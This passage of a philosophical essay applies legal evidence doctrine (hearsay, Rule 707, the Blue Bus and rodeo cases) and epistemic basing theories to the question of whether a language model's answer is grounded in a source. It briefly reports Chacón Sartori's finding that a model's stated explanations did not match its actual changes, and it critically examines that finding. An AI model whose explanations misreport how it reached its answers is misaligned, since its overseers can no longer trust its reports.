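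Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. A witness generally can't repeat what another person told her, however knowledgeable that person was, and Bellin thinks the same should hold for what a program "told" her. The clerk's testimony would then be inadmissible unless an exception applied. This approach has the advantage of using a framework judges know well, and it puts the burden on whoever wants to use the output.

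One reason to doubt that hearsay fits, given in Furman's report, is that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But courts also exclude hearsay when the speaker is dead, so the lack of anyone to question could equally support Bellin's view. The exceptions to hearsay pose a harder problem, because some, such as the one for damaging remarks about oneself, rest on human psychology and have no obvious counterpart in a program. A judge would probably rely on the catch-all exception in Rule 807. To decide whether the clerk's program was trustworthy enough for that exception, the judge would have to ask about its data, method and error rate, much as under Rule 707.

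In *Machine Testimony* (2017), Roth treated the machine as a source in its own right, arguing that some machine output depends on the machine's credibility, much as testimony depends on a witness's. A program can mislead because of its design, because its output is ambiguous or because its analysis is faulty. Cross-examination won't reveal these faults, so she proposed other safeguards, including access to the program before trial, rules for its design and operation, and the chance to challenge its output in front of the jury. The driver's lawyer could learn more by running the program on a hundred gray clips of cars whose colors he knows than by questioning the clerk for an hour. Roth also supports Rule 707, and suggested that it should cover "computer-generated conclusions", which would exclude printouts and simple copies of data.

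The Justice Department would rather have no Rule 707. Its representative told the committee that judges can already require experts or further information under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. She also worried that a new rule would cover technologies that courts use routinely and that combine AI with other software. Another reason to wait is that a definition of AI written in 2026 could be badly out of date by 2029. But Rule 611 gives judges discretion but sets no standard of reliability, so a defendant facing the clerk's screen would depend on the judge choosing to use it.

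None of the redraft's four requirements concerns perception. The lawyer would not have to show that the program saw a red car, only that it had adequate data and a sound method and applied the method properly. Rule 702, rather than Rule 602, may therefore be the nearest legal model for an AI's answers, though that doesn't settle whether overseers should follow it. The fourth requirement comes closest to testing the basis of a particular answer. An expert who guesses has not applied her method to the case, even if she owns the right textbook, has an excellent record and guesses correctly.

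## What makes a reason the basis of a belief?

If an expert witness owns the right textbook but guesses, they have good evidence available and don't use it. In *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Ye describes a standard philosophical example of the same problem. Two students, Anna and Barry, have both done exceptionally well in their papers and exams, and each expects an A for the course. Anna expects it because of her results, while Barry expects it because he hopes it is true. They have the same evidence, and both will probably be right, but Barry's belief seems worse than Anna's.

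Both students have propositional justification, meaning they have good reason to expect an A. Only Anna has doxastic justification, meaning she expects it on the basis of that reason. The basing relation is the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. That reason can be a bad one. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, imagines a juror who hears strong evidence that a defendant is innocent but can't make up his mind. He then reads in his horoscope that he should see the best in people, and decides on that basis that the defendant is innocent.

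Having a basis for a belief is different from being able to state it. In *Well-Founded Belief*, Bondy and Carter call this view the current orthodoxy among epistemologists but note some dissent. A person can believe something for good reasons and be too nervous to remember them when asked, or believe it for bad reasons and notice the good ones only when pressed. Barry might well start talking about his exam results if a lawyer cross-examined him about his A.

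### When a reason causes a belief in the wrong way

On the simplest theory, a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes it. This gives the right result in Anna's case, and most philosophers who write about basing accept some version of it. The reason doesn't have to be what first produced the belief, because it can also cause the belief by sustaining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* compares a sustaining reason to a rope that holds up a hanging plant.

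A reason can help cause a belief without being its basis, as an example from Alvin Plantinga shows. You suddenly see Sylvia, become rattled, drop your cup of tea and scald your leg. Your belief that you see Sylvia has helped cause your belief that your leg hurts, but it isn't your reason for thinking that your leg hurts. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and they have found it hard to say what makes it deviant.

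Kevin McCain's answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, defines causes by what would happen if someone intervened on them. A person's belief is based on a set of reasons at a given time if it meets three conditions:

1. Each reason is a direct cause of the belief, so that some change to the reason would change the belief even with all the other causes set aside.
2. Each reason is an actual cause of the belief, and not merely something that could have caused it.
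3. The reasons are sufficient together. If one switched off every other direct cause and left these reasons alone, the person would still hold the belief.

In Plantinga's example, the pain directly causes your belief that your leg hurts, but seeing Sylvia does not directly cause it, because once you are in pain you would hold that belief whether or not you had seen her.

This solution has a drawback when one inference leads to another. Suppose a detective infers from a train ticket that a suspect was in Leeds, and then infers that she can't have committed a burglary in London that day. On McCain's theory, the detective's second belief is not based on the ticket, because the ticket caused it only through the first. McCain replies that the second belief still depends on the ticket. But if someone asked the detective why he had ruled out the suspect, he would probably mention the ticket, and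 it would be odd to tell him that this wasn't his reason. Ye rejects the requirement that a basis cause a belief directly, on similar grounds.

John Turri allows indirect causes. He holds that something is among your reasons for a belief if it causes the belief in a way that manifests at least some of your cognitive traits, such as a habit of trusting your eyes or of reasoning in a certain pattern. The sight of Sylvia doesn't count as a reason for believing that your leg hurts, because nobody has a habit of inferring leg pain from seeing her. Ye objects with the case of Joe, who always runs when he believes he is late for class and always notices when he is running. Joe therefore has a stable habit of believing he is running whenever he believes he is late, but being late isn't his reason for believing he is running.

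Turri could reply that this habit isn't cognitive, because it includes a physical step, Joe's running. Ye answers that ordinary inference also includes physical events, namely brain activity. This answer seems insufficient, because brain activity is plausibly what Joe's thinking consists of, whereas his running is something he does as a result of thinking.

Ye's own theory concerns why the reason caused the belief, rather than the route it took. A belief is based on a reason if the reason causes the belief, and does so because the person believes that the reason supports it. Ye compares this to a computer mouse. Your click makes the cursor move, but only because engineers built the computer in a certain way. Anna's results are like the click, and her belief that good results lead to good grades is like the engineers' work, because it enables the results to cause the belief she bases on them.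 You don't believe that seeing Sylvia is evidence of a sore leg, so the spilled tea doesn't make seeing her the basis of your belief.

On this theory, Barry's hope is the basis of his belief only if he thinks that hoping for an A makes getting one more likely. Otherwise the hope merely causes the belief. Ye accepts this and doubts that anyone can base a belief on something they consider irrelevant to its truth. Some people will find that hard to accept, since wishful thinkers rarely regard their wishes as evidence.

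### The superstitious lawyer

In 1971 Keith Lehrer argued that a reason can be the basis of a belief without causing it. His example is a lawyer whose client has committed seven murders and is accused of an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and a reading of them convinces him that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then goes through the evidence and finds a complicated argument that proves the client innocent, and he can see that it is a good one. But the murders are so horrible, and he wants so much to believe that the killer has been caught, that the argument alone could never have convinced him. Only his faith in the cards sustains his belief. Lehrer thinks the argument nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge.

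Alvin Goldman found the example "unconvincing." If the lawyer believes in his client's innocence solely because of the cards, Goldman thinks it wrong to say that the lawyer knows his client is innocent, or even that his belief is justified. Robert Audi added that the lawyer would have believed the client's spouse was guilty if the cards had indicated it. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, answers Audi by supposing that the lawyer knows the cards are completely reliable. But then the cards would justify the belief by themselves, and the example would reveal less about the argument. Bondy and Carter take a position between Lehrer and Goldman, holding that the lawyer's belief is plausibly justified and well based but falls short of knowledge.

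The lawyer resembles a language model that recalls "Berlin" from its training and then cites a document that contains the same answer. On Goldman's view, finding good support afterwards doesn't change the basis of the belief, while on Lehrer's view it can, provided that whoever finds the support also recognizes it as support. This disagreement makes it risky to rest a method of oversight on intuitions about the lawyer.

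Marshall Swain tried to accommodate Lehrer's verdict within a broadly causal theory. He argued that a belief can be based on a reason that didn't cause it but would have in the right circumstances. Swain calls such a reason a pseudo-overdeterminant. To test whether the lawyer's argument is one, we can imagine that the card reading never happened but that he still has both the argument and the belief. He must then no longer want the client convicted, since without the cards that desire would have stopped him from believing in the client's innocence. Without that desire, the argument would have caused the belief, so Swain counts the argument as a basis for it.

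One objection, from Joseph Tolliver, suggests that Swain's theory counts too many beliefs as bases for others. A physics student measures the length of a pendulum and calculates its period, the time it takes to complete a swing. She knows that she could also calculate the length from the period. If she had held both beliefs without ever measuring the length, her belief about the period would have caused her belief about the length. Swain's theory therefore seems to imply that she bases her belief about the length on her belief about the period, when in fact she did the reverse. One could reply that she would have needed to make a further inference, which Swain's test shouldn't allow.

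The second objection, from Korcz, is harder to answer. Suppose the argument shows that the client couldn't have obtained the murder weapon, but the card reading convinces the lawyer that he is innocent and that only his character kept him from the murder. She therefore dismisses the argument and assumes that he somehow got the weapon. Without the cards, the argument would persuade her. On Swain's theory, the argument is therefore a basis of her belief, even though she has considered and rejected it.

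### Believing that a reason is good

Doxastic theories explain Lehrer's verdict more directly. On these theories, a belief is based on a reason if the person believes that it is a good reason for the belief. The lawyer recognizes that the argument proves his client innocent, so on this view his belief is based on it. Tolliver adds a condition to handle his pendulum case. Roughly, learning the reason must make the person more confident that the belief is likely to be true. Learning the pendulum's length makes the student more confident in her belief about its period. But learning the period doesn't make her more confident about the length, because she needed the length to work out the period.

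But people can be wrong about their own reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ezekiel, who believes whatever his cult leader tells him. The leader tells him that his belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. Ezekiel accepts this, but it would be absurd to conclude that his belief about what he had for breakfast now rests on his belief in God.

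Korcz describes the opposite mistake. Wiley has read so much about roadrunners that he has many mental images of them. He sees a blur cross a desert road and correctly concludes that it was a roadrunner, because he knows that small blurs in this desert usually are. He then misremembers the blur as a clear view of the bird. If someone asks how he knows, he will cite a clear view that he never had. Young children pose a further difficulty, since they seem to believe things for reasons before they have any idea what a good reason is.

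Korcz's own theory combines the causal and doxastic approaches by allowing two ways to establish a basis. First, the reason can cause or sustain the belief through a chain consisting only of beliefs, perceptions, sensations and inferences, as long as the person hasn't rejected the reason. This excludes the teacup, though Korcz admits that it is hard to specify which events count as internal. Second, the person can believe that the reason is a good one, and believe this because of the reason and the belief themselves. The lawyer meets this test because he has examined the argument, but Ezekiel fails it because he only took his leader's word for it. Critics call the combination ad hoc. The defense is that people do take account of evidence in two ways, sometimes by reacting to it and sometimes by reflecting on it.

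The dispositional account avoids the question of how the belief came about. Bondy's summary in *Epistemic basing relation* (2017) is that a belief is based on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. If Anna learned that the university had mixed up her results with someone else's, she would stop expecting an A. Barry would go on hoping and believing. If you learned that the woman you saw was Sylvia's sister, your leg would still hurt. And if the lawyer found a flaw in his argument, he would still trust the cards, so this account agrees with Goldman. It also suggests testing whether a belief is based on a reason by changing the reason and seeing whether the belief changes. Experiments that edit a model's source to see whether its answer changes follow the same logic.

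### Two reasons where one would do

That test can fail when a person has more than one good reason. Suppose a scan and a blood test each show conclusively that a patient has a certain disease, and the doctor believes the diagnosis because of both. If the hospital withdrew either result, the other would still convince her. The simple dispositional account then implies that she bases the diagnosis on neither. Philosophers call such a belief overdetermined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that an overdetermined belief is based on both reasons, provided that neither caused it deviantly.

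McCain's conditions give this result because they test each reason with the others set aside. If either the scan or the blood test is set aside, what the doctor believes depends entirely on the other.

A reserve reason is harder to detect. Korcz borrows an example from Jonathan Kvanvig, in which a timer turns on a lamp at seven o'clock and someone would have turned it on by hand if the timer had failed. Similarly, the doctor might have made up her mind from the scan alone and ignored the blood test, although she would have relied on it if there had been no scan. McCain's second condition excludes the blood test because it didn't cause her belief, while Swain's theory includes it because it would have caused her belief without the scan. Removing evidence can't show whether she used both tests or only the scan, because the cases differ in how she formed the belief, and in both it would survive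 the loss of either test but not the loss of both.

### Reasons since forgotten

People also keep beliefs long after forgetting the evidence for them. Most can't remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, but they still seem justified in believing it. Moore repeats Goldman's example of Sally, who read in the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her health. Two years later she still believes it but can't recall where she learned it.

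If a belief can be based on whatever first caused it, Sally's is still based on the article. Swain's definition allows this because it covers reasons that a person has or once had, but Korcz's requires the person to have the reason now. Anyone who agrees with Korcz has to find Sally another reason or concede that her belief is unjustified. One candidate is her sense of certainty, since she could reason that she feels sure about broccoli and that such feelings have usually proved right. Moore instead grants that unconscious reasons can be a basis, because Sally once reasoned from them consciously or could become aware of them again.

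Suppose Sally has a twin who read the same claim in a broccoli grower's leaflet and has also forgotten where she read it. The twins now feel equally sure, and neither can tell whose source was better. Sally's belief is better than her twin's if the forgotten source is the basis, but the two beliefs are equally good if the basis is the feeling of certainty. In either case, Sally has lost something by forgetting, because if the newspaper retracted the article, she wouldn't know that the retraction concerned her belief.

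### Can a language model base an answer on a reason?

All these theories concern beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have any. Moore argues that basing can hold only between mental states. A brain tumor might cause a belief, but the belief would not be based on the tumor. If he is right, a document can be the basis of a model's answer in the strict sense only if the model has mental states.

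Storing information is not enough for belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that we can learn about local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow knows nothing about wildlife. They argue that a belief must also be defective if it is false. If you aren't the head chef of a French restaurant, believing that you are is defective, but imagining it isn't. Pre-training gives a model's internal states the function of predicting text, and a false state might do that very well. Hofweber and colleagues therefore doubt that a model has beliefs right after pre-training. Later training can reward truthful answers and so make truth part of the states' function. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters can reward only what the raters think is true, but people have the same problem because they learn much of what they know from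 others.

Other philosophers require less for a system to have beliefs. Language agents are systems built around a language model that store their plans and observations as English sentences. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of theories of belief allow these agents to have beliefs, though theories that require a humanlike internal organization may not. According to *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, belief depends only on behavior and conscious experience, so if behavior is what matters, language models may soon have beliefs or may already have them.

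One objection to these views is that a model's answers change with the wording of the question, which suggests that the model has no stable belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this by asking models about the same case in 16 ways. Some prompts asked for a probability, such as the chance that a patient has kidney disease, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. They inferred a single number for a model's degree of belief from its answers to one kind of prompt, then used that number to predict its answers to the other kind. They tested 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, a game of hidden roles called Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The predictions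 were much less accurate for weaker models.

This is good evidence that it is useful to describe capable models as having beliefs, at least about yes-or-no questions like these. It doesn't show what the beliefs are based on. The inferred number measures how strongly a model leans towards an answer, and Anna and Barry could have the same number. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs change as it reasons through a problem, so its belief at the end of a long answer may differ from the one it started with.

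Even a model with beliefs might not hold them for reasons. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) discuss Paul Boghossian's requirement that someone making an inference take the premises to justify the conclusion. They consider the case for reasoning in models fairly weak on such demanding views, but stronger on views that require only the right kind of transition between internal representations, such as one that follows a general rule instead of a memorized association. Theories of basing divide similarly. Some could apply to a system without beliefs if its answer took the place of the belief, and others could not.

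| Theory | What it requires | Could it apply without beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| McCain | The reason directly and actually causes the belief | Yes, if a document can count as a reason |
| Turri | The causation manifests a cognitive trait | Perhaps, if a stable way of processing text counts as one |
| Swain | The reason causes the belief or would have caused it | Yes, but documents the model never used might count |
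| Dispositional | The belief would change if the reason went away | Yes |
| Tolliver and Ye | A belief that the reason supports the conclusion | No |
| Korcz | An internal cause, or a belief that the reason is good | Only the causal half, and only if "internal" can cover a network |

The claim that a model used a source is therefore modest. It means that changing the source would tend to change the answer, which is close to the dispositional account and to the first of McCain's conditions. It doesn't require the model to have beliefs, but it has the same problems as those theories. For example, a model that has memorized Germany's capital and also reads it in a document is like the doctor with two tests.

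Deviant causation can occur too. Suppose a crude model answers any question about a capital with the city its document mentions most. Given a document stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it answers "Berlin," and if someone changes the name to Hamburg throughout, it answers "Hamburg." The document supports the answer, and the model used the document. But the model would also have answered "Berlin" if the document had stated that Berlin was not the capital. Moore favors requiring that a reason cause a belief in virtue of the support it provides, which would exclude this case. Testing for this would require changing what the document states about the capital while leaving the names alone.

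Models respond to evidence to some extent. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that they were confident and accurate when given true evidence, but responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. Irrelevant evidence made them less confident, although it should have made no difference.

Camilo Chacón Sartori goes much further in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, arguing that the outputs of language models systematically lack proper basing. In his experiments, when a model tried to make compiled programs run faster, its changes succeeded 31 percentage points more often than its explanations of them were correct. When it adjusted the settings used to train another model, 90% of its explanations were correct but only 60% of its changes succeeded. He concludes that the model's actions did not come from its explanations.

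The results don't establish this. Like Wiley, the model could have had a good basis for its successful changes and misreported it. It could also have based its failed changes on the correct explanations, just as a doctor can base a prescription on a correct diagnosis and still choose a drug that doesn't work. Even if Chacón Sartori is right about explanations and actions, his experiments don't test whether a model's answer is based on a document it has read.

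When a model answers from parametric memory, its position is similar to Sally's. The training texts caused the answer, but the model no longer has them. Swain's definition would still allow those texts to be the basis. Alternatively, the basis could be the memorized pattern, since the model has that when it answers. On that view, two models could have equally good bases for the same answer even if one memorized it from an encyclopedia and the other from a joke website.

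## Why care about the basis if the source is usually right?

Suppose one language model learned its facts from an encyclopedia and another from a joke website, yet both answer 95% of users' questions correctly. A user who only wants correct answers seems to have no reason to prefer the first model.

Philosophers of law test this reasoning by keeping the chance of error the same, changing the kind of evidence, and asking whether a court should give the same verdict. Most people think it shouldn't, but after almost fifty years philosophers still disagree about why.

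### The rodeo and the bus

Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, imagines a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organizers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether a particular spectator, A, paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that A didn't pay is therefore 0.501. A civil court is supposed to find for the plaintiff if the claim is more likely true than false, so the organizers should win a suit against A. But they have the same evidence against every other spectator, so they could collect 1,000 more admission fees, although only 501 people owe them anything. Cohen finds this absurdly unjust and concludes that the civil standard can't refer to mathematical probability.

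The rodeo is an odd test because its numbers are so close. Upholding every suit would make 499 people pay twice, while dismissing every suit would let 501 pay nothing. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) adds that real courts don't start with a defendant and then ask whether that person committed some vaguely specified act.

The bus case avoids both problems, and it comes from a real accident. One night in early 1941, a bus in Winthrop, Massachusetts, forced Betty Smith's car into a parked car and drove on. She couldn't identify the bus. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001) recounts that she showed that only one company, Rapid Transit, was licensed to run buses on that route. The trial judge kept the case from the jury, and the state's highest court agreed, because a private or chartered bus could have been responsible. The court conceded that "perhaps the mathematical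 chances somewhat favor" her claim, but held that this was not enough.

Philosophers have turned this into the Blue Bus case. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) gives a version in which the Blue Bus Company owns about 70% of the buses in the area, and nothing else indicates whose bus caused the harm. Courts typically won't hold the company liable on that basis. In a second scenario, the evidence is instead an eyewitness who identifies the bus as one of the company's, and she is right in about 70% of the cases where she makes that identification. Courts would readily base a verdict on her word, even though the chance of a mistake is about 30% in both scenarios.

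One reason to refuse the first verdict is that, if courts repeated it, the Blue Bus Company would pay for every accident involving an unidentified bus, including those its rivals caused. Courts could fix this by making each defendant pay in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* calculates that a company with an 80% chance of having caused $1,000 of damage would pay $800. Courts almost never use this rule. Although it gets the totals right, it is unfair to individuals, because a rodeo spectator who had already paid in full would still owe about half the ticket price.

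### Evidence with a causal link

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, starts from the difference between what jurors do and what onlookers do. If an onlooker says that the defendant is guilty, nothing happens, but if the jury says so, other people impose a penalty. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is unjust for a jury to impose liability if it would be just luck that its verdict is true.
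2. To avoid relying on luck, the jury needs evidence that guarantees the verdict.
3. Evidence about an event can guarantee the verdict only if it has an appropriate causal connection with the event.
4. A company's share of the traffic has no such connection with whose vehicle caused this accident.

In her version the vehicles are taxis, and Red Cab operates six in ten of them. If the taxi looked red to a witness, that would supply the missing connection, because its being red would explain why it looked red. Evidence can also supply the connection by helping to explain what happened. If Red Cab had thrown its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would help explain why one of them caused an accident. Statistics can supply the connection too. If a company's workforce differs sharply in race from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the difference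 and the company's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

To support the first premise, Thomson imagines a puzzled jury that convicts on a coin toss. The defendant may be guilty and deserve the penalty, but the jury still acted unjustly. She thinks something similar is true even when guilt is likely. In another case, Tice fires 95 pellets at a man and Simonson independently fires five. One pellet kills him, and nobody can tell whose it was. Tice is 95% likely to be the killer, but Thomson thinks a jury that convicts him of murder on that figure would be right only by luck.

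Thomson's account has trouble explaining why a guarantee is worth having if the jury can't be sure it has one. A witness who is right 70% of the time gives the jury at most a 70% chance of a guarantee. Thomson accepts this, and asks only that jurors in a civil case think it more likely than not that their evidence guarantees the verdict. But if a 70% chance of a guarantee is good enough, it's unclear why a 70% chance of being right isn't, since a company that pays for someone else's accident loses the same amount whichever standard the jury used.

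Charles Nesson had offered a different explanation a year earlier, based on how verdicts affect the public. He argued that trials teach people how to behave by announcing what happened. People can accept a verdict based on an eyewitness as an announcement that the Blue Bus Company caused the accident, because they can't easily put a number on the jury's chance of error. A verdict based on the ownership figures would look like a bet, since everyone could see the 30% chance that it was wrong. Shaviro's *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* describes Nesson's example, in which 24 of 25 prisoners in a yard murder a guard while the other hides in a shed. Any one of them is 96% likely to be guilty, but convicting him on that figure would mean openly admitting that he might be the one who hid.

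*A Ride on the Blue Bus* also reports the obvious reply, that the law shouldn't depend on hiding from people how it reaches its decisions. The eyewitness verdict is just as likely to be wrong, and on Nesson's account it is better mainly because the risk is harder to see. By Nesson's reasoning, an AI company could justify adding citations because they reassure users, whether or not they make the answers more reliable.

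### Would the verdict have been different?

Enoch and colleagues begin with lotteries. If you hold one of a million tickets and the draw has taken place, you can be almost certain that you lost, but you don't know it. If you instead had a one-in-a-thousand chance and then read in a newspaper, which occasionally misprints the results, that another ticket won, you seem to know that you lost, even if your remaining chance of having won is again one in a million.

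They suggest the difference is that your belief in the second case is sensitive, meaning that you most probably would not have held it if it had been false. If your ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed your numbers and you would have believed it. The lottery odds would have been the same whether you won or lost. Likewise, if a Red Bus had caused the accident, the eyewitness probably would not have identified it as a Blue Bus, but the Blue Bus Company would still own 70% of the buses and the court would still hold it liable.

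A program that checks whether two drugs interact could have the same fault. Suppose 95% of the pairs in a test are harmless, and the program answers "harmless" every time. It scores 95%, but it would also answer "harmless" for a lethal pair. So a program can score high even if its answers don't depend on the facts.

A model can use a source without its answer being sensitive to the facts. A sensitive answer would change if the facts changed, which usually requires someone to keep the source up to date. If a model reads every answer from an abandoned web page, its answers won't change when the facts do.

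Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two systems of criminal courts for their children to live under. Courts in system A convict only on sensitive evidence, or only when they know the accused is guilty. Courts in system B are less careful about this but less likely to convict an innocent person. The three argue that choosing A would be a kind of fetishism.

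They care about sensitivity for a practical reason, adapted from Chris Sanchirico's work on evidence of bad character. Suppose John is outside a stadium where 98% of the crowd got in without paying. If courts convict on that figure, they will convict John whether or not he buys a ticket, so the threat of punishment gives him no reason to buy one. The threat deters him only to the extent that he is more likely to be punished if he sneaks in than if he pays. A camera that usually catches gatecrashers and rarely catches anyone else would make that difference large, but statistics about the crowd make it almost zero. The law therefore deters John only if it would not punish him if he paid, and that condition also makes his conviction sensitive if he sneaks in.

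This explains the stadium case better than the bus case. If the Blue Bus Company had to pay for every accident involving an unidentified bus, it would save the full cost of each accident it prevented, so it would still have good reason to drive carefully. Its rivals would not have that reason. But if courts ignore the ownership figures, no company has to fear a lawsuit over an unidentified bus. Enoch and colleagues concede that incentives are more complicated for companies, and that courts should take statistics as seriously as other evidence where the practical reasons don't apply.

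The philosopher Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, argues that sensitivity doesn't separate good evidence from bad even in the standard cases. Suppose the witness did see a Blue Bus, but hates the company and would have blamed it whatever she saw. Her testimony isn't sensitive, yet a court with no reason to doubt her can properly rely on it. Smith also imagines a riot in which 100 people carry televisions out of a store and only one has paid. The evidence against Joe is that he is one of the 100. If he stole on impulse, he would otherwise have gone home without a television, and this evidence wouldn't exist. The evidence is therefore sensitive, but it would still be wrong to convict him on it.

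Smith also points out that the court can't tell whether the evidence is sensitive until it has decided whether Joe is guilty. If he is the one honest customer, the evidence is not sensitive, because the same figures hold even though he is innocent. This is a serious problem for a court, which can't rerun the riot. Someone testing a language model can change a document and ask the question again, but they would still need to find out separately whether the document is accurate.

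### Errors that need explaining

Smith's own proposal is that the two kinds of evidence differ in whether an error would need explaining. If the eyewitness was wrong about the bus, there must be some explanation, perhaps that she was lying or that another company had copied the logo. No explanation is needed if the ownership figures pointed to the wrong company, because three in ten buses belong to someone else and this happened to be one of them.

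In Smith's terms, the eyewitness's testimony provides "normic support" and the figures do not. Evidence *E* normically supports a claim *P* if it would take more explaining for *E* to be true and *P* false than for both to be true. "Normic" refers to what is normal, which can differ from what is frequent. Any particular ticket in a lottery of 100 will probably lose, but its winning would not be abnormal. Smith proposes that courts hold someone liable only if the evidence as a whole normically supports their liability. He would also keep a probability threshold, because many small possibilities of error can make testimony unreliable even if each error would need explaining.

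A court can apply this standard to the evidence in front of it without first deciding what happened, which is an advantage over sensitivity. But Enoch and colleagues object that it is mysterious what makes something call for an explanation. They also ask why the law should care whether a mistake calls for an explanation, since the mistake seems just as harmful to the person who suffers it either way. Smith admits that his theory is less complete than theirs in this respect.

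People who run AI systems may have a better reason than courts to care about the basis of an answer. If a model gives a wrong dose because it read a misprint, someone can find and correct the misprint, along with every other answer that came from it. If the model guessed wrong, there is no particular error to trace, only a tendency to guess. An error with an explanation is more useful for preventing the next one, although the patient is no better off.

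### A DNA match and nothing else

DNA evidence is a good test of these theories because it comes with explicit probabilities and courts rely on it anyway. It usually confirms suspicions the police already had. The hard case is a cold hit, in which the police run a crime-scene sample through a database and it matches someone with no other known connection to the crime.

Smith's standard would rule out convicting on a cold-hit DNA match alone. Two people can share a profile by chance, and that coincidence, however unlikely, would need no special explanation. Enoch and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. If the suspect had not committed the crime, the police probably would not have found his DNA there, so the match is sensitive. Relying on it also doesn't weaken deterrence, because someone planning a crime can hardly know that a sample will match him even if he commits no crime.

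Thomson's approach suggests that whether a DNA match can identify a suspect depends on how rare the profile is. She imagines a witness who saw that a killer was one-legged, bald, very tall and left-handed. If one man in ten million fits this description and there are a billion men, about 100 men fit it, so a defendant who fits it has only a 1% chance of being the killer if there is no other evidence. But suppose the witness also saw that the killer had a single eye in the middle of his forehead, and the defendant is almost certainly the only man alive who does. Then her account identifies him, because the killer's appearance caused what she saw. A sufficiently rare DNA profile might identify a suspect in the same way.

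Courts haven't settled the matter. Smith cites convictions that rested on little more than a cold hit, but also acquittals and reversals on appeal. He thinks the conflict between such convictions and his own standard may be a reason to criticize the convictions, but may also be a reason to reject the standard.

### The truths that exclusion loses

Jeremy Bentham thought courts should exclude much less evidence of any kind. When he published his *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* in 1827, English courts generally refused to hear the parties to a lawsuit, or anyone else with a financial interest in it, because they might lie. Bentham replied that a court can hear a doubtful witness and disbelieve him, but if it refuses to hear him, it may lose a truth that nobody else can supply. He would have excluded relevant evidence only if hearing it caused more expense, delay or distress than it was worth.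 If jurors might give weak evidence too much weight, he thought the judge should warn them.

In a hundred accidents like the one in the Blue Bus case, a court that always held the company liable would be wrong about 30 times, while one that never did would leave about 70 victims without compensation they were owed. Ross argues in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps* that refusing to act on statistics can be a serious injustice to those victims. He draws on lawsuits over pharmaceutical and industrial negligence in which several companies could have caused the harm and no evidence singles one out. He concludes that courts should sometimes impose liability based on statistics alone.

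Bentham's argument is stronger against excluding evidence than against treating it as insufficient. A judge could let the jury hear that the Blue Bus Company owns 70% of the buses and still require more evidence before the jury can find the company liable. That requirement might encourage the victim's lawyer to look for a witness or check the company's repair records. Requiring better evidence may prevent more errors than it causes when that evidence is easy to get, but when none exists, as in Ross's cases, the requirement only leaves the loss with the victim.

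### Reliable processes and a clairvoyant

Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) is the best-known statement of the idea that reliability is what matters. On his view, called reliabilism, a belief is justified if it came from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. By this standard, wishful thinking is a bad basis for a belief because it often produces false ones. The joke website would be a good basis if its contents were accurate enough.

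The basis of an answer still matters under reliabilism, because we have to know which process produced a belief before we can judge how reliable that process is. Suppose a model takes 90 of every 100 answers from documents and gets 98% of those right, and guesses the other ten and gets half of those right. Overall it is right about 93% of the time. A user who knows only that figure will trust the guesses far too much. A user who also knows whether an answer came from a document or a guess can use the accuracy rate for that kind of answer.

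It is often hard to say which process produced an answer. The same process could be described as "answering a question," "answering a medical question" or "answering a question about children's doses from memory," and the AI may have a different record of accuracy for each. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The Blue Bus case has a version of it, since a company could own 70% of the buses in town but only 20% of those running at one in the morning.

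Laurence BonJour argued in 1980 that reliability isn't enough to justify a belief, even when nobody doubts which process produced it. His character Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. As far as Norman can tell, the belief came from nowhere. BonJour thinks it is irrational for him to hold it, but reliabilism seems to imply that the belief is justified.

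Goldman replied that Norman neglected a good way of checking his belief, since he should have reasoned that if he had such a power, he would probably have noticed signs of it by now. This criticism may apply to most people who suddenly feel certain where the president is, but BonJour stipulated that Norman has no evidence for or against having the power, so the reply partly changes the example.

Norman's position also differs from that of someone who has checked his record. If his sister has written down his last thousand announcements and found every one correct, she has an excellent reason to believe the next. An overseer who has tested a model on a thousand questions is more like her than like Norman, and can reasonably trust the model without understanding how it works. But the sister's record supports only announcements of the kind she checked. If Norman starts predicting the stock market,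 she needs to know whether those predictions come from the same power.

### What a good origin adds to a true belief

A belief can also come from a good source and be true only by luck. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that such cases, now called Gettier cases, are a problem for the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Smith retells one from Roderick Chisholm. You see what looks like a sheep in a meadow and conclude that there is a sheep there. The animal is a disguised dog, but there happens to be a real sheep behind a hill. Your belief is true and you have good evidence for it, yet you don't know that there is a sheep in the meadow.

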